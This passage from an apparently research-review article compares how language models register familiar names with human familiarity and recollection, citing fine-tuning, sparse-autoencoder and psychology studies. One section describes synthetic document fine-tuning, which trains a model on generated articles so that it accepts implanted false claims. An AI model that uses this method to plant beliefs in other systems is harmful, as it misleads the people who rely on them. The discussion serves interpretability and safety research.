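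The difference may depend on how much the name helped the models predict the answer. Dang and colleagues usually trained for only three passes, but the model needed about twenty to learn most of the new facts. During those three passes, a new person's name was little help in predicting the answer, so the model could learn to ignore names and rely on the rest of the question. Such a habit would affect answers about familiar and unfamiliar people alike, so it would be weak evidence about whether the new names had become familiar.

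Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, looked for traces of such training in sparse autoencoder latents. They fine-tuned three models on seven question sets of equal size, in which the share of facts unknown to the model ranged from 0% to 100%, and searched the middle layer for latents whose activity rose or fell steadily with that share. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.3% of development questions correctly after training only on known facts and 17.8% after training only on unknown facts. Steering the model trained on unknown facts with the best single latent raised its accuracy to 23.8%. The model trained on known facts could also state about 78% of the facts recovered this way.

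So part of the lost knowledge was still in the model. But the best interventions pushed the latents well beyond their values in either version of the model, so the result doesn't show that these latents cause the forgetting. Two of the most effective latents respond to places, cities and countries rather than to unfamiliar names in general. The study also tracked the facts the models were losing rather than the names they were learning.

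### Believing a fact and recognising a name

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model to accept a false claim. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, and researchers train the target model on them. If the documents describe Michael Jordan as a hockey player, the model may come to accept this, but his name was already familiar. Training on documents about Wilson Brown, an unfamiliar name, could make the name familiar whether or not the model accepted their claims.

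Most studies of this method concern belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025), by Slocum and colleagues, examines whether implanted claims affect related answers, survive challenges and have internal representations like those of genuine knowledge. According to Sutradhar and Roger's summary, claims implanted through synthetic documents met all three criteria, while claims supplied in the prompt did not meet all three. Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and were consistent with one another, and realism mattered much less. Replacing made-up people and institutions with famous ones also made little difference, so the model evidently did not need to recognise a source to learn from it.

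Sutradhar and Roger examined implanted claims with a Jacobian lens. It works like the logit lens but first applies a matrix J that estimates how a middle layer's hidden state affects the last layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(J x))

Researchers used a lens fitted to the original Qwen3-8B to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" ranked highly while the model was producing an answer. The count was high when the original model dealt with a false claim, but low when a model trained on synthetic documents dealt with a claim those documents had taught it. The trained model still registered other false claims as false. This is evidence that training changed how the model represented the claim it was taught, although the lens might miss signs of doubt that took a new form after training. The count does not measure whether a name is familiar.

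Training on documents about a single false claim made Qwen worse than the unmodified model at answering the same questions about whether entities were real or fictional, including invented ones, even though the documents were not about those entities. A model trained on documents about thousands of different claims, each stated in the prompt, kept most of this ability. Training can therefore make a model more likely to treat a name like the Ondari River as real, even without any documents about it.

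### A test with three groups of names

No published study appears to have tested whether recognition latents or a familiarity probe respond to an entity that a model has just learned about. The closest work is Gottesman and Geva's test of the KEEN probe after fine-tuning, but they trained the probe to predict accuracy and used existing entities.

A direct test would randomly assign made-up names to at least three groups. The first group would not appear in the training text. The second would appear only in sentences that give no information about the person, such as lists of meeting attendees, with the kinds of meeting shuffled so that no name is associated with a particular topic. The third would appear equally often, but in varied biographies. Random assignment would prevent systematic differences between the groups in spelling and token count, which *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*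 could only partly control for.

Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest adding a fourth group of entities, each named in only one biography that the model reads repeatedly. The model would see these names alongside facts but might not encode the facts in its representations of the names. The table shows how a familiarity signal should change under three explanations.

| What changes the signal | Untouched | Name only | One repeated biography | Varied biographies |
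|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the name | No change | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Facts stored at the name | No change | No change | Small rise | Rise |
| General effects of training | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |

More than one explanation could be true at once, so the sizes of the differences matter. If the average score rose by 0.05 for untouched names, 0.20 for name-only ones and 0.45 for those with varied biographies, exposure to the name would account for 0.15 of the rise and the facts for another 0.25. Researchers would also need to probe for the taught attributes to confirm that the repeated biographies left few facts at the name, because a model trained on many other biographies may store them there anyway.

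Researchers would need to fit the familiarity probe on real entities before the new training, as Gottesman and Geva did with KEEN. They would also need to score real names that do not appear in the new training text. If those scores changed too, the familiarity direction itself might have moved. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia would be a convenient starting point, because their annotated training data would help confirm that a made-up name was new to the model.

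Testing refusal would require a chat model and a carefully chosen training format. Question-and-answer pairs about new people reward the model for answering, so it might refuse less often even if their names still looked unfamiliar. Training on documents avoids most of this problem. The model might then answer questions about name-only people, about whom it knows nothing, as readily as questions about famous people. If so, researchers could copy the familiarity signal from a name left out of the documents into a name-only one and see whether the refusals returned.

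## Comparison with familiarity and recollection in human memory

In an experiment similar to the name-only test, psychologists showed participants names without any information about who the people were, and later measured whether the names seemed famous. The experiment is part of a large literature on how people recognise things, much of which separates familiarity from recollection. Language-model researchers have borrowed the word "familiarity", and some have compared models with human memory directly.

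### Recognising a man without placing him

Familiarity is the initial sense of having met something before, and recollection is the retrieval of details about the earlier encounter, such as when or where it happened. The standard example comes from Mandler's *Recognizing* (1980). A passenger sees a man on a bus and is sure of having seen him before, but can't say where. The passenger considers places they might have met, such as work, and eventually realises that the man is the butcher from the supermarket. Mandler used the term "retrieval" rather than "recollection", and it included working out who the man is.

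Mandler proposed that familiarity comes from the item itself. Repeated encounters gradually bind the features of a face or word into a more coherent whole. Retrieval depends on the item's links to other things, such as the supermarket. If Mandler is right, a change in how an item looks or sounds should make it less familiar. In one experiment Mandler cites, simply repeating a word to oneself improved later recognition only when the test voice matched the rehearsed one.

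Mandler points out that the butcher on the bus is an unusual case, because the two processes normally work together. In an earlier model by Juola and colleagues, people accept an item at once if its familiarity is above a high threshold, reject it at once if its familiarity is below a low one, and search their memory only if it falls between the two.

### Two processes or one strength

Yonelinas (2002), in *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity*, reviewed 30 years of research on dual-process models, in which people can recognise something by either route. Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues (2010), in *Recollection and Familiarity*, describe a mathematical version. Every item has some degree of familiarity, and a person accepts it as old if this exceeds a chosen criterion. Recollection works differently, because it brings back details of some studied items and nothing useful about the rest.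 If R is the probability of recollecting a studied item and F is the probability that its familiarity exceeds the criterion, then

P(old) = R + (1 − R) F

Suppose R is 0.4 and F is 0.5. The person recognises 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of the studied items. Some experiments also ask participants whether they remember details of seeing an item or just know that they saw it. This person should report remembering 40% of the items and just knowing 30%.

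The rival view is that one graded memory strength explains both kinds of report, without a second process. People say that they remember an item when their memory of it is strong, and that they just know it when the memory is weaker. On this view, the passenger on the bus has a weak memory of the butcher.

To test these views, researchers had participants study pairs of words and later distinguish the original pairs from rearranged ones. All the words were familiar, so participants had to rely mainly on recollection. The researchers plotted correct acceptances against false ones as participants became more willing to accept a pair. The plot should curve if recognition relies on a single graded strength, and be nearly straight if it relies on recollection with a threshold. The plots were nearly straight, and Yonelinas and colleagues report that well over 50 published experiments have replicated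 this result.

They consider this strong evidence for two processes, but they are defending their own model. They accept that a single-strength model can explain some results for individual items. They also note that participants sometimes claim to remember an item but can't give any details, so such reports alone can't settle the dispute.

Evidence from brain damage is also contested. People with amnesia often have severe trouble recollecting events but can still tell old items from new ones by familiarity. Yonelinas and colleagues therefore assign recollection to the hippocampus and familiarity to regions outside it, though they acknowledge this is controversial. Wixted and Squire (2010), in *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, say that researchers are still investigating how far each process depends on the hippocampus. If both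 processes depend on a single memory strength, damage might weaken all memories, leaving few strong enough to feel like recollection.

### Names that seem famous

Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, designed an experiment in which familiarity and recollection would lead to opposite answers. They asked 40 students to read aloud a list of non-famous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf and Valerie Marsh. Half of the students also listened to a stream of digits for three odd numbers in a row. The researchers then told all the students that none of the names on the list was famous, and asked them to pick out the famous names from a second list, which mixed names from the first list with new ones. The famous people on the second list were only moderately famous, such as Satchel Paige and Christopher Wren, so that students would judge by familiarity rather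 than by recalling what the person had done.

In another experiment, 32 students read the names with full attention, and half of them then listened for digits during the fame test. The table shows how often students in each experiment mistook non-famous names for famous ones.

| Stage at which attention varied | Attention | New names | Names read earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the list | Full | 31% | 19% |
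| Reading the list | Divided | 17% | 27% |
| Judging fame | Full | 18% | 13% |
| Judging fame | Divided | 14% | 28% |

Students who read the list with full attention could often remember that a name came from it and reject that name. Those who read it with divided attention failed to do so more often, and the name's familiarity made it seem famous. They were also generally less willing to call any name famous, but this can't explain the result because it should have affected names from the list and new names alike.

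In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 11 students who missed too many digits, leaving 16 in the divided-attention group. Students who did badly at the digit task produced results more like those of the full-attention group, so the size of the effect may not apply to everyone.

A further experiment, with 64 students, supports the idea of separate processes. Dividing attention reduced recognition of non-famous names on the list from 60% to 39%. But reading those names earlier increased how often students judged them famous by about the same amount in both groups, from 13% to 25% with full attention and from 14% to 25% with divided attention.

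Seeing a name can make it seem famous to people even if they learn no facts about the person. Nobody appears to have shown the same effect in a language model's recognition latents. Researchers could test for it by training a model on uninformative mentions of a name. They could also include Wilson Brown in a list of names early in a prompt and check whether the unknown-entity latent is weaker when the name appears again.

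### The feeling of knowing

People often sense whether they know an answer before they have retrieved it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, studied it with arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, some of which they repeated many times. Participants had to decide quickly whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or needed to calculate it. According to Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, participants had 850 milliseconds to choose, then 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose retrieval or 20 seconds if they chose calculation. Correct retrievals earned a large reward, which discouraged participants from always calculating.

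The choices were quite accurate overall. But participants' choices were better predicted by how often they had seen the parts of a problem than by whether they knew the answer. When the researchers changed only the operator, for example from multiplication to addition, participants were just as likely to choose retrieval, even though they did not know the new answer.

Participants probably did not choose retrieval because they had begun to retrieve an answer to the original problem, right or wrong. Schunn and colleagues tested this by including problems that participants rarely got to answer. On five of every seven presentations, the screen went blank as soon as a participant had chosen, so they neither worked out nor saw the answer. Participants still chose retrieval more often as they saw these problems more. Given the same total exposure time, they chose it about as often as for ordinary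 problems, although they knew far fewer of the answers (10% against 26%).

In *Knowing we know before we know*, Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) repeated the task while recording electrical activity from participants' scalps. In the 19 people they analysed, activity before successful retrievals differed from activity before calculations as early as 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. The researchers suggest that people first register how easily they perceive a problem. The signal did not appear in people who never retrieved an answer in time.

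Koriat (1993) proposed instead that the feeling of knowing comes from the attempt to retrieve the answer. Someone who can't recall a name but remembers its first letter may feel that they know the name. The feeling is usually accurate because the partial information people retrieve is usually correct, but incorrect information can produce it too.

In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) found evidence against this account using word pairs. Seeing the cue word beforehand raised participants' feeling of knowing without improving their recall, while generating the target word instead of reading it improved only their recall. But in another experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, earlier exposure to either the cue or the target raised the feeling of knowing.

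Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, combined the two accounts. Familiarity with the question affects the feeling of knowing first. People search their memory only if this familiarity is high enough, and what they find then affects the feeling too.

A language model's familiarity signal could likewise come from the name itself or from what the model retrieves about it. Embeddings already reflect how common a token is. But the general recognition latents in Gemma and Llama appear in the middle of the network, and in Haiku, features specific to Michael Jordan activate the known-entity features. These two findings fit Koriat's account better than Reder and Ritter's. An important difference is that Koriat's partial information concerns the answer to the question, while a model may retrieve plenty about a person that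 is irrelevant to the question.

People can also decide quickly that they don't know something. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed in 1981 that this happens when a memory search finds nothing relevant. When the search does find relevant facts, people take longer to say they don't know, because they first have to check whether those facts answer the question. *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended this work to stories in six experiments.

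In these terms, Haiku found nothing relevant about Michael Batkin but found relevant information about Andrej Karpathy. A person could take longer over the second question. A model that answers immediately can't extend the check in the same way, because it runs the same number of layers before its first word in both cases, but a model that writes out its reasoning first could.

### Recognition and recall in language models

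Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, adapted a 1967 experiment on people's memory for sentences. Orhan trained 19 models on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to have been in the models' original training data. The models, all small and old by today's standards, had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters.

Orhan tested recognition by comparing the model's loss on each studied sentence with its loss on a new one. The model passed if the studied sentence had the lower loss, which means that the model gave it a higher probability. Orhan tested recall by asking the model to complete a studied sentence from its first half.

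After one exposure, almost all the models had very high recognition accuracy, even when the new sentence differed from the one they had seen by only a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". When the new sentence was unrelated, they easily exceeded the estimated accuracy of people. None came close to perfect recall after one exposure, but most did after three.

Orhan then trained GPT-J on news sentences. Its recall of the original sentences fell sharply within about ten updates, while recognition mostly lasted much better. The contrast was clearest for sequences of random words, where recall fell to chance but the model could still distinguish studied sequences from unstudied ones.

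A single graded memory could explain this. Suppose training raises the probability of every token in a sentence from 0.1 to 0.3. The average loss falls from 2.3 to 1.2, which may well be enough to pass the recognition test. Recall can still fail, because the model always continues with the most probable token, and some other token may have a probability of 0.4. On this account, both tests depend on the same memory, but recall requires it to be stronger. The loss also reflects everything that affects the model's predictions, so the result doesn't show that the hidden state contains a separate familiarity signal.

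Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, cite dual-process research as a parallel to the gap between producing facts and verifying them. They trained eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on text containing ten paraphrases of each of 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked the models either to name the cure or to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

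The models consistently learned to verify facts before they could produce them. With further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually. When trained on a new answer to an old question, the models began to produce the new answer but accepted both as correct.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in larger commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When asked to verify a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning did not meaningfully help it produce facts. The smallest version, GPT 5.4 Nano, refused most open questions about sparsely documented facts but was less cautious when asked to verify answers about the same facts.

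To verify a fact, a model has to register that two things belong together, so the task is closer to recognising a pair of words than to recognising the man on the bus. This comparison holds only if the wrong answer is also familiar. If a proposed cure never appeared in training, the model could reject it just because it is unfamiliar.

A test with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, deals with this problem better. The researchers asked models whether a song had held a particular position in a given week. Models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten, and most likely if it had held the position just one week earlier or later. Accepting a song that held the position in a different week is similar to how Jacoby's students knew a name without remembering that they had just read it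 in a list.

The gap between verifying and producing facts doesn't require two kinds of memory. Davidson and colleagues point out that verification usually means choosing between two responses, while producing an answer means selecting a sequence of tokens from the full vocabulary. They describe the two abilities as needing different amounts of exposure, a difference that a single graded memory strength could also explain.

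### How far the comparison goes

Like the passenger on the bus, a language model can recognise someone without being able to say much about them, as the smallest Bielik model did with famous athletes. Familiarity can also contribute to a wrong answer, as it apparently did when Haiku credited Karpathy with someone else's paper. This error is closer to a feeling of knowing based on partial information than to false fame, because Haiku's answer drew on a real association between Karpathy and deep learning, whereas Jacoby's students had no information about Sebastian Weisdorf.

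The comparison with recollection is weaker. Dual-process studies mostly test whether people remember a particular occasion, such as reading a word in a list, whereas studies of entities test whether a model can state a fact. A person can know that Michael Jordan played basketball without remembering when they learned it, so attribute extraction is not recollection in this sense. Research on the feeling of knowing is a better match, because much of it concerns whether people can produce an answer.

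Ordinary training also gives a model no explicit record of when it read a passage. Text in the model's prompt is the closest equivalent to a list that a human participant has studied. In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters a list of 48 words to memorise. When the list and the question were in the same prompt, the model correctly judged whether each word it was asked about was on the list. When the list came earlier in the conversation, the model judged 46% of the listed words to be on the list, but also 41% to 50% of the unlisted words. The first result only required the model to consult the prompt, and the second was no better than guessing. Neither shows how the model recognises names from its training data.

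It is also unclear whether models have two separable processes. In people, dividing attention reduced recognition of the list but not the effect of familiarity. The evidence from models is less complete. Changing Gemma's known-entity latent did not improve its answers, but training Llama to process famous names like unknown ones also reduced the attributes it retrieved at those names. If the familiarity signal mainly reflects how much the model has retrieved, a single strength may describe the model better than two processes. A stronger test would change the facts stored at a name without changing its familiarity signal.

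Another difference is that people can experience a sense of knowing. Koriat (2000) argues that unconscious rules of thumb produce a conscious feeling, which influences what people deliberately do. A direction in a model's residual stream can influence its output without any such feeling. A model's answers about what it knows can also disagree with its internal signal, as Gemma 2 2B's did.

Human familiarity doesn't always involve full awareness either. Jacoby's students could misjudge a name because they had read it earlier, without remembering reading it. Paynter and colleagues suggest that the brain may register a problem's familiarity before the person becomes aware of it. These early, automatic effects resemble a model's familiarity signal more closely than the conscious feeling of recognising the man on the bus does.
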